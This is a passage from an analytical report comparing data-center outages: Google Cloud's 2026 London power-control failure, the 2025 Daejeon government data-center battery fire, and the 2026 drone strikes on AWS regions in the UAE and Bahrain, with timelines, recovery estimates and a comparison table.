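Having a second controller made no difference because both ran identical logic and read the same sensors, which made this a common-cause failure. The standby PLC would have helped if the active one had lost power or broken down, but here it was bound to produce the same error. Neiss (2026), in *Google Cloud: Steuerungsfehler legte Cloud-Zone lahm*, also concludes that identical control logic can disable equipment even when an operator has duplicated it several times.

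A duplicate controller loses most of its benefit if even a small share of faults affect both controllers. Suppose, using invented figures, that each controller fails to start the generators 1% of the time and that one fault in ten affects both. They then fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as if their faults were independent, and shared faults cause more than nine in ten of those double failures. A third identical controller would hardly have helped, because the shared faults would have affected it too.

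Two controllers with different software would be safer, but not if both relied on the voltage of a disconnected cable. Google's correction adds a different kind of input, the position of the breaker. The company has not said that it will give the two controllers different logic, so any remaining mistake in their shared program could still disable both.

Nobody noticed the flaw earlier because ordinary power cuts don't expose it. If both cables lose power, both sensors read zero and the generators start. The flaw matters only when one breaker is open, its cable is live and the other feed fails. Google hasn't said how it ran the test on 14 October, but the test would not have revealed the flaw if staff started the generators by command.

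If repairs left a building on one feed for two weeks a year, and each feed failed once every five years, the remaining feed would fail during repairs about once in 130 years. An operator with a hundred such buildings should expect this about every 16 months. Google is checking the PLCs at its sites with similar layouts and equipment around the world, but hasn't published any findings.

An attacker would not need this coincidence if a falsified reading could produce the same result. The accident shows only that when the controllers wrongly register a healthy supply, working generators do not start and staff may also lose their remote controls.

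### Eighty minutes without power, six hours without service

This table uses British time. The alert and storage times come from Google's final report and differ by a few minutes from those in earlier versions.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 06:53 | Feed A fails and the batteries take over |
| 07:00 | The batteries run out and the servers stop |
| 07:04 | Monitoring alerts Google's engineers |
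| 07:54 | The standby supply is working |
| 08:20 | Power is back in the data halls |
| 08:50 | Storage devices begin their recovery |
| 11:13 | Enough storage is ready to prepare for customers' traffic |
| 11:45 | Traffic starts to return |
| 13:08 | 99.5% of virtual machines are healthy |
| 19:00 | The last databases in Cloud SQL are working |

The halls were without power for 80 minutes, but Google counts the main outage as 6 hours 8 minutes, nearly four-fifths of it after power returned.

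Google Cloud says the delay was mainly due to its storage devices having shut down uncleanly. Saving a customer's file usually takes several steps. A storage system may first hold the new data in fast memory, then write it to disk, update an index and send copies to other machines. In an orderly shutdown, the system stops accepting requests, finishes these steps and records that it has done so, which lets it rely on the data on its disks when it restarts.

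A sudden loss of power can interrupt any of these steps. The index might point to data that never reached the disk, or two copies of a file might differ. The system then has to read its logs, complete or undo unfinished changes, and compare copies before anyone can rely on the data. Google hasn't described its own checks, but says they took a long time because there were so many devices. Its engineers held back services that would have made recovery harder. Some customers also waited longer because the engineers were trying to prevent data loss. Google reported no ruined hardware.

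An orderly shutdown might have saved up to 2 hours 23 minutes, the time storage recovery took to reach the point where Google could prepare to readmit traffic. That was half of the time between the return of power and the recovery of most virtual machines. The saving might have been smaller because Google also wanted to verify its backup power before letting customers return, and staff were resetting and testing the generator controls during the same period.

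London's 2022 outage is another reason for caution. Google's engineers shut that building down deliberately, yet its virtual machines didn't start to return until six hours after the cooling came back. The 2026 restart covered far more of a zone and took less than five hours after power returned. Google may have become better at restarting its systems since 2022. The 2022 shutdown may also not have been very orderly, since all the virtual machines stopped within two minutes.

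The engineers who run the cloud services could hardly have managed an orderly shutdown, because they received their first alert four minutes after the servers had stopped. Software could have begun the shutdown while the batteries still had charge. But if it had acted after three minutes and the generators had started after four, it would have caused an outage that the batteries were there to prevent.

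The sudden loss of power did have one advantage over a cooling failure, because servers without power produce no heat. Google reported no overheating.

The length of the blackout also did not depend on repairing the generators, because power returned over the standby line. If someone had wrecked the generators, the halls could still have had power by 08:20. Google would then have had to choose between running the zone without generators and making its customers wait until they were replaced.

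### The surviving zones run short of capacity

The other two zones never lost power, but customers there had trouble too. At 07:09, Google's systems and its customers' own programs began automatically moving work to those zones. Databases switched to their standby copies, queries went to new machines, and customers tried to start replacement servers, all at about the same time.

Suppose three equal zones each use 60% of their capacity. If one fails and all its work moves, the other two must each run at 90%. If all three normally use 70%, the remaining two would each need 105%, more than they have. Google hasn't said how full its London zones were, and much of the failed zone's work stayed offline instead of moving. But the surge in demand filled the available capacity in places. Requests queued, some returned errors, and some customers couldn't start replacements. Google gave priority to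 customers with reserved capacity, and customers could not reliably create new virtual machines until 12:46.

A customer who plans to rent spare machines only after a failure competes for them with every other customer who has the same plan. Keeping machines running in another zone costs more, but the customer doesn't have to find capacity after the failure.

The second problem was with control functions, the programs that track which resources exist and where, and that create, move or delete them. Some of these programs in working zones depended on records in the failed zone and had to wait for their requests to time out. This delayed new jobs even where machines were free to run them. Google's engineers eventually changed the routing so that requests no longer went to the failed zone.

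Disks with copies in two zones, which should have survived, also had problems. Google says the zone failed in an unusual sequence that its failure-detection systems did not always recognize. Some Cloud SQL databases switched to their standby copies immediately, but those with disk problems had to wait. Most of these recovered by 09:00, after power had returned to the failed zone, so their standby copies had been of little use during the blackout. In AlloyDB, another database service, late notifications delayed some automatic switches by up to 95 minutes.

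Google had similar problems with two-zone disks in London in 2022. After one zone's failure spread through its Frankfurt region in October 2024, Google Cloud promised to make its disk service more resistant to regional problems. The 2026 outage suggests that this work was unfinished or didn't cover the sudden loss of a whole zone.

Apigee X, which manages requests between companies' programs, keeps three copies of its data and needs two of them to agree. The copies should be in three different zones, but for a small number of clusters, a scheduling mistake had put two in the zone that lost power. The remaining copy could not form a majority, just as Coinbase's two surviving nodes couldn't in Virginia. Apigee's errors lasted 7 hours 19 minutes, longer than the main outage.

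A failure in one service could also bring down another. Looker, Google's business-analysis software, relies on Google's database and container services (containers are packaged programs that can run on many machines). About 45% of Looker's instances stopped responding. Engineers restarted its messaging software and reduced the share to 15% within about two hours, but problems in the container service then raised it back to 35%.

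Some safeguards worked. Bigtable, a database service, switched customers who had copies of their data in several zones to healthy zones, which had enough capacity for them. Dataflow, one of the services that stalled in 2022, sent nearly all new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute and lost no data. Losing one zone therefore did not have to cause wider trouble in the region.

### Banks, courts and a long silence

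Revolut, a digital bank, had the most visible trouble. *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (Ingham, 2026) reports problems with its card payments, transfers, cash withdrawals, trading platform and sign-ins. Revolut said customers' money and data were safe. A source close to the matter blamed the Google outage, according to CNA's *Google Cloud services down in UK; banks and public sector report issues* (2026). Some of Revolut's services were still degraded at 17:00, almost four hours after Google's main recovery, according to *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026), which contrasts Revolut with Monzo, a rival that has built a completely separate backup bank.

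Lloyds, Halifax and HSBC also reported disruption, according to ABC News' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026). Lloyds seems to have been less affected, since it said customers could log in normally but some had problems with certain services.

Longer lists of victims may be less reliable. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes courts, hospitals and Royal Mail. But KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* attributes the reports about Royal Mail and the National Health Service in England partly to Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints. Royal Mail said its deliveries were unaffected. The courts, however, had trouble with the video platform they use for some remote hearings. *Which suppliers could you not work without for a day?* (Heaton, 2026) attributes this to Google's power failure, while Ingham wrote on the day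 that the connection was unclear.

Google found no impact on its own services outside the London region, but companies elsewhere can depend on servers there. Inside IT's *Grossausfall bei Google Cloud* (2026) reports that the outage affected bank customers in Switzerland. Heaton points out that London is Google's only UK region, so customers who wanted to leave it but stay in the country had no other Google region to move to.

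Customers had to make these decisions with little information. The first public notice in Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) appeared at 09:35, more than two and a half hours after the servers stopped. It mentioned errors across the region and offered no workaround. Google didn't name the failed zone or mention a power problem until 12:12, when much of the recovery was over. A customer with a standby system might have started it sooner if Google had said at once that a whole zone had lost power. Google now plans to link its internal alerts to automatic notices.

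Since July 2026, three months before the outage, the Bank of England and two other financial regulators have directly overseen Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle as critical suppliers. In Singapore, by contrast, the central bank could act against DBS but not against Equinix. British banks are still responsible for managing their suppliers and planning for failures, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the three regulators, said on the day of the outage that it was talking to Google and the affected firms.

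### Practicing the manual recovery twice a shift

Google corrected the controllers on the day of the outage and checked them again on 26 October. It also cut the active feed and moved the full load to the generators to test whether they would start by themselves before the batteries ran out. This tests the start signal much better than turning the generators on by hand. The company froze planned maintenance at similar sites and required extra approval for unusual configurations. It also plans to have a second team recheck the control code after a new building opens.

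The staff now practice the emergency procedure twice per shift. It covers restoring the active feed, starting the generators manually and switching to another supply, all before the batteries run out. The batteries are supposed to last about five minutes, but on 20 October the manual transfer to the standby line took about an hour. Practice can shorten the time people spend deciding what to do, but it seems unlikely to make the same transfer twelve times faster on its own. Starting the generators by hand looks more promising because it avoids the transfer between utilities. The drills also help with unforeseen faults, provided the manual controls don't depend on the failed PLC.

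The building's electrical supply took much longer to return to normal than its services did. The utility located the cable fault on 26 October, and Google initially expected to return to both main feeds by the end of the month. In its final report, Google moved the date to 17 November, four weeks after the outage. Until then, the building was to stay on the standby line, with the generators as backup.

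## Daejeon, September 2025: a battery fire that destroyed equipment

On the evening of Friday 26 September 2025, sparks from a lithium-ion battery started a fire in a server room in Daejeon, South Korea, at the main data center of the National Information Resources Service (NIRS). NIRS houses computer systems for much of the government. The fire burned out one room, but 709 systems stopped, and the government needed 95 days to restore them all. Engineers had to replace a roomful of equipment, whereas in London, Sydney and Virginia most of the machines survived and needed only power, cooling and a careful restart.

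### The work that started the fire

The batteries belonged to the building's UPS and stood in the same room as the servers. When the center opened in 2005, NIRS kept its batteries in the basement, but it began putting them beside the servers after adopting a cloud system in 2012. This history comes from a former official's account in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by the government's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) for rebuilding the state's computer systems. In 2022, a battery fire at an SK C&C data center interrupted Kakao and Naver, two of the country's largest online services. According to The Korea Times (2025), the workers in Daejeon were separating the batteries from the servers because of that fire.

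Sparks set off thermal runaway, in which a battery generates heat faster than the heat can escape. A burning battery can heat nearby ones until they ignite, and this fire burned all 384 batteries in the room. Firefighters took ten hours to contain the fire and nearly 22 to put it out, The Korea Times reported. About 100 people left the building safely, and one worker suffered minor burns.

South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its findings in September 2026. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the auditors presumed that sparks between two battery racks started the fire. Workers were dismantling the racks without having fully cut the power or properly insulated the cable terminals. The Asia Business Daily reported that NIRS had at first insisted the sparks came 40 minutes after the power was turned off. Both accounts could be partly true, because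 a battery keeps its charge after someone disconnects the supply.

NIRS also didn't know who was doing the work. It had hired two companies, but the job went through a chain of illegal subcontracts to two firms that weren't registered for electrical work. When a site manager told NIRS that outside personnel were coming, it didn't check who they were. Yet five months before the fire, a NIRS official had turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The accident therefore exposed weak access control as well as weak fire safety.

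The response was slow too. The fire manual called for staff to cut the power to the room and bring waterproof sheets before the firefighters arrived. They did neither, and they asked the firefighters not to use water because it might damage the equipment. The room had power until 23:02, almost three hours after the fire began. Holding back the water did not save the equipment in the room, which burned out.

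### One burned room, 709 stopped systems

NIRS shut down every system in the building between 02:50 and 06:20 the next morning. The National AI Strategy Committee gives no reason, but cooling on the lower floors had evidently stopped, because staff had to restore it before restarting anything there. The shutdown of those floors was probably protective, like Google's in London in 2022.

The systems fall into three groups:

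| Condition of the equipment | Where | Systems | What recovery required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact but switched off | Rooms 1 to 6, on floors 2 to 4 | Most of the other 613 | Cooling, then a restart |
| Contaminated with dust | Room 8 and storage in room 7, on floor 5 | The rest of the 613; no separate count | Cleaning, then power and a restart |
| Destroyed | Room 7-1, on floor 5 | Up to 96 | New equipment or a move to another site |

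The figure of 96 destroyed systems is a maximum because officials described the damage differently. The Asia Business Daily's headline was *96 Systems Completely Destroyed, Four Weeks Expected for Relocation and Setup*, but Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, describes the same 96 as "directly damaged". Some may have had equipment that engineers could repair.

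The total number of affected systems is also not fully certain. The government first counted 647 (436 public services and 211 internal networks). It raised the total to 709 two weeks after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

Whichever total is right, at least six systems stopped for every one that burned. An attack that destroyed a single room could therefore take a whole building offline if the other rooms depended on the same cooling, power or storage, or if the operator had to shut them down to make the building safe.

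The fire came just before Chuseok, one of the country's main holidays. It disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards, the state's procurement system and the website where families reserve cremations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Officials lost their email and used private messaging apps instead.

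### The shared drive with no backup

The worst loss was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of officials' work files. Within a week, the government had judged the files difficult to recover because they had no backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. The other 95 of the group's 96 systems had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*.

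The interior ministry said that the center copied most systems every day, both within the building and to a remote site, but that G-Drive's structure did not allow external backups. An unnamed source in Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* blamed its size. Size alone is a weak explanation, because one copy would fit on 43 ordinary 20-terabyte disks. More likely, the system's designers made no provision for a second copy, and nobody later paid to add one.

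With a backup, officials would have had their files back within weeks. Engineers would first have needed to find storage for the 858 terabytes, and transferring them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would then have taken about eight days.

On 31 October an official said there was "no significant data loss", according to The Asia Business Daily. That is hard to reconcile with the loss of G-Drive, unless the official meant only the systems running again by then. Even restoring 100% of systems would not mean that all the data was recovered, because a system can be counted as restored when its data is gone.

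### Ninety-five days

| Date in 2025 | Days after the fire | Systems restored | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 62 of 647 | 9.6% | The Asia Business Daily |
| 4 October | 8 | No count given | 17.8% | Tom's Hardware |
| 9 October | 13 | 193 of 709 | 27.2% | The Asia Business Daily |
| 15 October | 19 | 309 of 709 | 43.6% | The Asia Business Daily |
| 21 October | 25 | 424 of 709 | 59.8% | The Asia Business Daily |
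| 29 October | 33 | 584 of 709 | 82.4% | The Asia Business Daily |
| 31 October | 35 | 631 of 709 | 89.0% | The Asia Business Daily |
| 14 November | 49 | 696 of 709 | 98.2% | The Asia Business Daily |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 of 709 | 100% | The Asia Business Daily |

After the cloud failures, most services came back at about the same time and a few took longer. In Daejeon, a small group of systems came back within about 16 hours of the first restarts, and then recovery slowed sharply. Engineers restored about 13 systems a day from 29 September to 9 October. The pace rose to 18 a day by 21 October and 22 a day in the last ten days of October.

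Destroyed hardware can't explain most of the delay. On 15 October, nearly three weeks after the fire, 400 systems were still down, at least 304 from outside the group of 96. Dust was one obstacle. Workers finished cleaning room 8 on 5 October, but it had no power until 11 October, and they did not finish cleaning the storage in room 7 until 17 October. Some intact servers on the lower floors may have kept their data on that storage and been unusable without it.

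Poor planning added to the delay. The auditors found that NIRS had set no target times for restoring its systems and had started with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 systems that needed the fastest recovery, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four. Officials did give some preference to important services. By 15 October, 77.5% of those in the top grade were working, compared with 43.6% overall.

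The need to replace hardware delayed recovery of the destroyed systems. On 21 October the cabinet approved 152.1 billion won for the recovery, including 130.3 billion to buy or rent computer equipment. The National AI Strategy Committee doesn't give delivery dates, and NIRS may have ordered some equipment before it received the money. A NIRS official told the committee that many systems had no disaster recovery arrangements and few had up-to-date copies elsewhere, so staff spent a long time buying machines and restoring backups by hand.

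Relocation caused the longest delays of all. Three days after the fire, the government expected to move the 96 systems to its center in Daegu within four weeks. In the end it moved only 16 and restored the rest in Daejeon. The cabinet approved money for moving 15 of them on 11 November, more than six weeks after the fire, and the last three were not running until 29 December. The final 2% of systems therefore took up almost half of the 95 days. (The ministry's count in November was 13 systems still to restore in Daegu, so three of the 16 may have been finished by then.)

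Missing backups had little effect on this curve, since nearly all the destroyed systems had backups. G-Drive did not, so its files would have stayed lost no matter how quickly new disks arrived.

### Interruption and destruction

After an interruption, recovery depends on restarting machines and checking their data. After destruction, it depends on things the operator may not have:

time to restore a destroyed system = longest wait for hardware, a usable room or a copy of the data + time to install and test

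Suppose, using invented figures, that new servers take four weeks to arrive, preparing a room takes two weeks, and fetching a backup takes one day. If these happen in parallel and installation then takes a week, the system is back after five weeks. Preparing the room in one week would not shorten the total, because the servers would still take four weeks to arrive. Getting the servers in two weeks would cut it to three weeks. If no copy of the data exists, the system cannot be restored even once the servers and room are ready.

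Two other fires support the distinction. In October 2022, a fire at SK C&C burned batteries, but Kakao's servers stopped because the building lost power, not because they burned. Kakao took about five days and seven hours to restore its services fully. That is long for an interruption, and it happened partly because Kakao had not duplicated some of the tools it needed to switch to other sites. In March 2021, a fire in Strasbourg destroyed one data center and part of another belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud. Even customers in the neighboring buildings that survived waited about two weeks or longer for service to return, and some customers whose servers and backups both burned never got their data back.

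Recovery at Daejeon took three months, even though the government had a working center in Daegu to fall back on, its suppliers were not serving other victims, and the cabinet was willing to pay. After an attack that destroyed the same equipment, the wait for hardware could be longer if many operators needed replacements at once.

### What the loss cost, and what a second copy costs

NIRS put the damage at 59.7 billion won, or 107 billion at replacement cost. The auditors commissioned an analysis that estimated the loss at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including the cost to society. NIRS's figures look too low to cover the full loss, because the cabinet had approved more than 130 billion won for equipment alone, although some of that may have paid for upgrades.

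Before the fire, NIRS had no systems running live in two centers. One agency had asked for a recovery system for a top-grade service in March 2024, and NIRS refused until it had settled its policy. The government now plans to run 13 systems live in two places for 212 billion won, and to copy the data of another 121 to a second site for 94 billion. That comes to about 16.3 billion won for each live system and 0.8 billion for each of the others. The 13 are probably larger systems, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but the higher cost helps explain why operators fully protect so few services.

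The cheaper option would have saved G-Drive's files, but officials would still have had to wait for servers before they could read them. The committee also wants separate stored backups for systems that have a live copy. This is sensible because a mistaken or malicious deletion is repeated in the live copy almost at once.

The government intends to close the Daejeon center by 2030. In October 2026 it said that its most important systems should recover from a disaster within an hour (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*). Agencies with recovery sites will have to hold a realistic drill at least once a year, modeled on those of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned company that tests its recovery site by cutting all power to its headquarters without warning. Such a drill would have been more likely to expose the network faults that annual tests missed at the two banks in Singapore.

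## The Gulf, March 2026: drone strikes on cloud data centers

On the afternoon of 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit an AWS data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. By the next morning, drones had also hit a second AWS site in the UAE, and one that landed close to a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it. This damage was deliberate, whereas faults and mistakes caused the outages in London, Sydney, Singapore and Daejeon. The strikes therefore provide a check on how well accidents predict the effects of an attack.

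Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Direct hits on data centers in two different zones would be an odd coincidence if the Corps hadn't planned them, though an armed force at war has reasons to claim accidental hits. It is less clear whether the first Bahrain strike was deliberate, since AWS hasn't said whether the drone was aimed at the data center and missed or was aimed at something else nearby.

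### The first day resembled an accident

AWS's UAE region has three zones, az1, az2 and az3. The drones hit az2 at about 16:30. (Times here are UAE time, an hour ahead of Bahrain.) In its public notices, AWS (2026) at first reported only a "localized power issue". Five hours after the strike, it added that "objects" had hit the data center and caused sparks and a fire, and that the fire department had shut off both the building's power and its generators. AWS was still waiting for permission to switch the power back on. The shutoff meant that the generators could not supply backup power, whether or not the drones had damaged them.

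The effects on the other two zones were much like those of Google's power failure in London seven months later. Customers rushed to start replacement machines in az1 and az3 and had to wait longer than usual for them. Some control functions depended on the failed zone, so customers could not, for example, move a network address from a failed machine to a new one until about 06:00 the next morning. But most services had moved their traffic away from az2 within three hours, and AWS said that customers with copies in several zones were not affected.

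At 09:56 on 2 March, AWS reported trouble in one of its Bahrain zones. Three minutes later it reported more trouble in the UAE, which turned out to be a loss of power in az3. Going by AWS's notices, az3 failed about 17 and a half hours after az2, although *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) calls the strikes simultaneous. Between the two failures, AWS advised customers in az2 to start replacements in the other zones or in another region, and those who chose az3 lost their machines a second time.

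AWS didn't mention drones until 04:19 on 3 March, nearly 36 hours after its first notice. It then described structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires. An earlier notice had also listed cooling systems among the repairs needed. AWS has never said how many servers or disks it lost, and The Stack reported that Amazon declined to answer questions outside its status page.

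### Why three zones were not enough

AWS designed S3, its main file storage service, to survive the total loss of one zone, and S3 kept working normally on 1 March when az2 failed. Once az3 failed too, customers had high failure rates both saving and reading files. They could not start new machines anywhere in the region, although machines already running in az1 should have kept working.

One possible reason the remaining zone couldn't supply the files is that it didn't hold complete copies. Storing a full copy of every file in three zones takes three times the space. A more compact method splits each file into two halves, stores each half in its own zone, and stores a combination of the two in the third. For example, if the halves are the numbers 5 and 8, the third zone stores their sum, 13. If the zone with the 5 fails, the system recovers it as 13 − 8. Any two zones can rebuild the file,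 and the total space is only one and a half times the size of the file. But a single zone, such as the one with the 13, can't rebuild the file alone.

AWS doesn't describe S3's method in its notices, but the service's recovery fits a method of this kind. By the afternoon of 3 March, software changes had made it possible to save new files and read them back. AWS said that full recovery of the older files depended on repairing the damaged sites.

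Zones protect against accidents because accidents rarely disable two at once. If each zone were down one day in a thousand, independently of the others, at least two of three would be down together about one day in 900 years. This calculation doesn't apply when someone is trying to hit all three. An attacker with an even chance of disabling each zone has an even chance of disabling two or more. The distance between zones offers little protection against drones, and *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) notes that AWS's fences, guards and cameras are meant to stop intruders rather than missiles.

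The losses in Bahrain are harder to explain than those in the UAE. The Bahrain region stayed available after losing one zone in March, although some services had errors, and became unavailable after a second zone was disrupted in April. AWS regions have at least three zones, according to Chan, yet AWS now says it can't restore anything held only in Bahrain. Either the rest of the region was damaged too, or its machines can't supply their data without systems that ran in the other zones. AWS hasn't said which. Its account of the UAE has a similar gap. In March AWS described az1 as operating normally, but in September it listed az1 among the "affected" zones where it was still trying to recover customers' resources.

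### Repairs under continuing threat

| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | az2 loses power; AWS expects recovery to take "multiple hours" | No reported damage |
| 2 March | az3 loses power; AWS now expects at least a day | One zone loses power; AWS expects at least a day |
| 3 March | AWS ends regular public updates | AWS ends regular public updates |
| 23 March | | Drone activity disrupts the region again |
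| 1 April | | A strike damages Amazon's operations |
| 30 April | Region can't reliably run customers' applications; repair to take several months | Whole region unavailable; repair to take several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in az2 can't be restored; work continues on az1 and az3 | Data held only in the region can't be restored; next update due in early 2027 |

AWS had posted nothing newer about either region by mid-November, eight and a half months after the first strike.

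AWS's early forecasts of how long recovery would take were far too short. It also underestimated recovery time in Virginia two months later, but only by hours. In the Gulf, it may not have been able to inspect the buildings properly at first. On 2 March it attributed the delay to repairs, staff safety and coordination with local authorities. It also warned customers that conditions in the region were unpredictable and that they should consider moving their workloads elsewhere, even while it worked to restore the sites.

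The warning proved justified when drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on the night of 23 March (The National, 2026). On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards threatened to target US companies, and the next day a strike damaged Amazon's cloud operations in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but didn't name the company. The Guards said they were targeting data centers that supported enemy military and intelligence operations, according to *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (News On AIR, 2026), which described the disruption as temporary. This strike probably disabled the second Bahrain zone, since AWS dates that loss to April, but AWS doesn't connect the two.

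Repeated strikes can make a repair take much longer than the work requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site needs 60 quiet days to repair and that new strikes come at random, once every 30 days on average:

chance of finishing before the next strike = e^(−60 ÷ 30) = about 14%

The disruptions in Bahrain came 21 days apart and then 9 days apart. An operator facing that risk might sensibly wait for the fighting to stop before installing scarce transformers and chillers. AWS hasn't said that it did this, but it was still planning its next update for 2027.

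In its September notices, AWS said it could not restore access to data and other resources that customers had kept only in az2 or only in Bahrain. It was still working on the other UAE zones and on replacing the damaged infrastructure, but gave no date for either. Some headlines overstated the notices, such as Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), which suggests that AWS had given up on the buildings. The sites were still offline as of mid-September, however, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

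Status labels are an even worse guide. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a copy of the UAE notices on an outage-tracking site, labels the outage "Minor". The database company MongoDB marked its own Gulf outage as resolved on 3 September in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), while explaining that it was still going on. At that point, MongoDB's customers in the UAE still had serious problems, and those in Bahrain had no working service. A list of outage lengths compiled from such labels would wrongly record this one as a minor outage that ended in September after six months.

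### Customers who got out in time

AWS says most customers in both regions are running again elsewhere, but it has given no numbers and has an interest in reporting a good recovery. In the UAE, these customers restored backups or copied out the data they could still reach. In Bahrain, most had moved before the region failed in April. AWS says it helped the rest restart from backups "where available" or find other ways to cope with losing access to their data, so some of them had no usable backup outside Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the result as permanent loss of customer data. Nobody has published how much data was lost or whose it was.

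Bahrain's customers had much more time to copy their data between strikes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, running at full speed, can copy about 79 terabytes in the 17 and a half hours between the failures of az2 and az3. It could copy about 3,200 terabytes in the 30 days between the first Bahrain failure and the strike of 1 April. Data held only in az2 became unreachable within minutes of the first strike, so those customers needed a backup made before the attack.

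Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan all reported outages, and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem went down. Christian lists these companies but doesn't say how long each took to recover. Christian describes "regional and global disruptions", while Chan found the effects localized and limited compared with AWS's earlier software failures. Chan's description seems more accurate, at least for the first days, because AWS's notices report serious problems only in the two Gulf regions.

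Banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep their data inside the country. Christian argues that such customers could not legally restore their services abroad and had to endure the outage, but gives no example of one. A second copy of the data with another provider in the same country would have satisfied that requirement and survived an attack aimed only at Amazon, but it would be less useful in a war where the attacker might strike several providers.

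Moving to a nearby region was also risky. Kong, whose software manages traffic between other companies' programs, lost several zones and had moved all its services to another region in the Middle East by 5 March, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Some customers kept getting errors until that afternoon, when Kong's engineers corrected address records that still pointed to the failed region. On 20 March Kong warned of degraded performance again and said it was working with AWS on the problem. Kong didn't name its new region, but AWS had only two others in the Middle East, in Bahrain and Israel, so Kong may have moved into the one that shut down a few weeks later. By the second day, AWS was recommending that customers move to Europe.

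By late March, Amazon said that many affected customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. How long their outages lasted depended on their backups and their own engineers, as it did for Coinbase in Virginia. The buildings would be out of use for the rest of the year, but that mattered little to these customers.

### What came from intent and what came from explosives

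Explosives and fire damaged the structures and power equipment, and fighting the fires added water damage. The fire also gave the fire department a reason to cut the power. An attack on power or cooling controls would do none of this directly. In London and Sydney, disks lost power or cooling, but nearly all their data survived and was available again after engineers restarted the machines. The permanent losses in the Gulf are therefore poor evidence of what an attack on controls would do, just as the burned equipment in Daejeon is poor evidence of what overheating would do to a data hall.

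The choice of several sites would also matter in an attack on cooling, because it doesn't depend on the weapon. S3 failed in the UAE when it lost its second zone, and it would presumably have failed in the same way if someone had stopped the cooling in az2 and az3 until their servers shut down. Recovery would have been different, because the older files would have become readable again once the cooling returned and the storage had finished its checks, which took hours or days after the accidents.

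An attacker can also choose to strike again. None of the accidents recurred after staff had fixed them, and operators could restart their equipment without worrying that someone would shut it down again. In Bahrain, the AWS region was hit again while the company was still recovering from the first strike. An intruder who kept access to a building's controls could also stop the cooling a second time, but engineers can remove that access, whereas AWS could do little to stop more Iranian drones.

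A false command to a chiller doesn't endanger repair crews the way a drone strike does. Staff might still have to delay restarting until they trusted their controls again, but the Gulf strikes don't show how long that would take.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the delay came from the threat and how much from the damage. The government in Daejeon needed 95 days to restore its systems with nobody attacking the site, while AWS had not restored either Gulf region after 198 days. This suggests that the threat added to the delay, but AWS had several damaged buildings in two countries and Daejeon had one. Comparing az2 with az3 would be better, since drones hit both directly and the danger to staff was presumably similar. AWS has given up on the data held only in az2 but is still working on az3, which suggests that the physical damage differed considerably. AWS has published nothing about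 the condition of the equipment in either.

The distinction also matters for choosing a defense. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would protect servers from drones, but their cooling systems would still have to release heat above ground, and a false signal could close a valve as easily as it did in Singapore.

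## Recovery times and damage compared

AWS's Gulf data centers were still out of use eight months after the first strike, while most of the accidents were over within a day or two. The table compares ten cases. Where the loss of power or cooling was gradual, shutdown and plant times start at the first alert. "None reported" means the operator described the failure without mentioning such a loss, and "unknown" means nobody has published enough to tell.

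| Case | Trigger | Time to shutdown | Plant restoration time | Service restoration time | Recovery tail | Equipment damaged | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, London, 2022 | Heatwave | 3 h 32 min | 7 h 40 min | 18 h 23 min | 22 h | None reported | Temporary data only |
| Oracle, London, 2022 | Heatwave | Unknown | Unknown | Under 15 h | About 6 h | None reported | None reported |
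| Hospitals, London, 2022 | Heatwave | 44 min at Guy's | 4 h 30 min at Guy's | About 6 weeks | Over 3 weeks | 145 servers; a storage array | Up to a day's changes on 11 servers |
| Microsoft, Sydney, 2023 | Voltage dip | 2 h 53 min | 3 h 31 min | 12 h 10 min | 3 days 21 h | Several storage parts | None reported |
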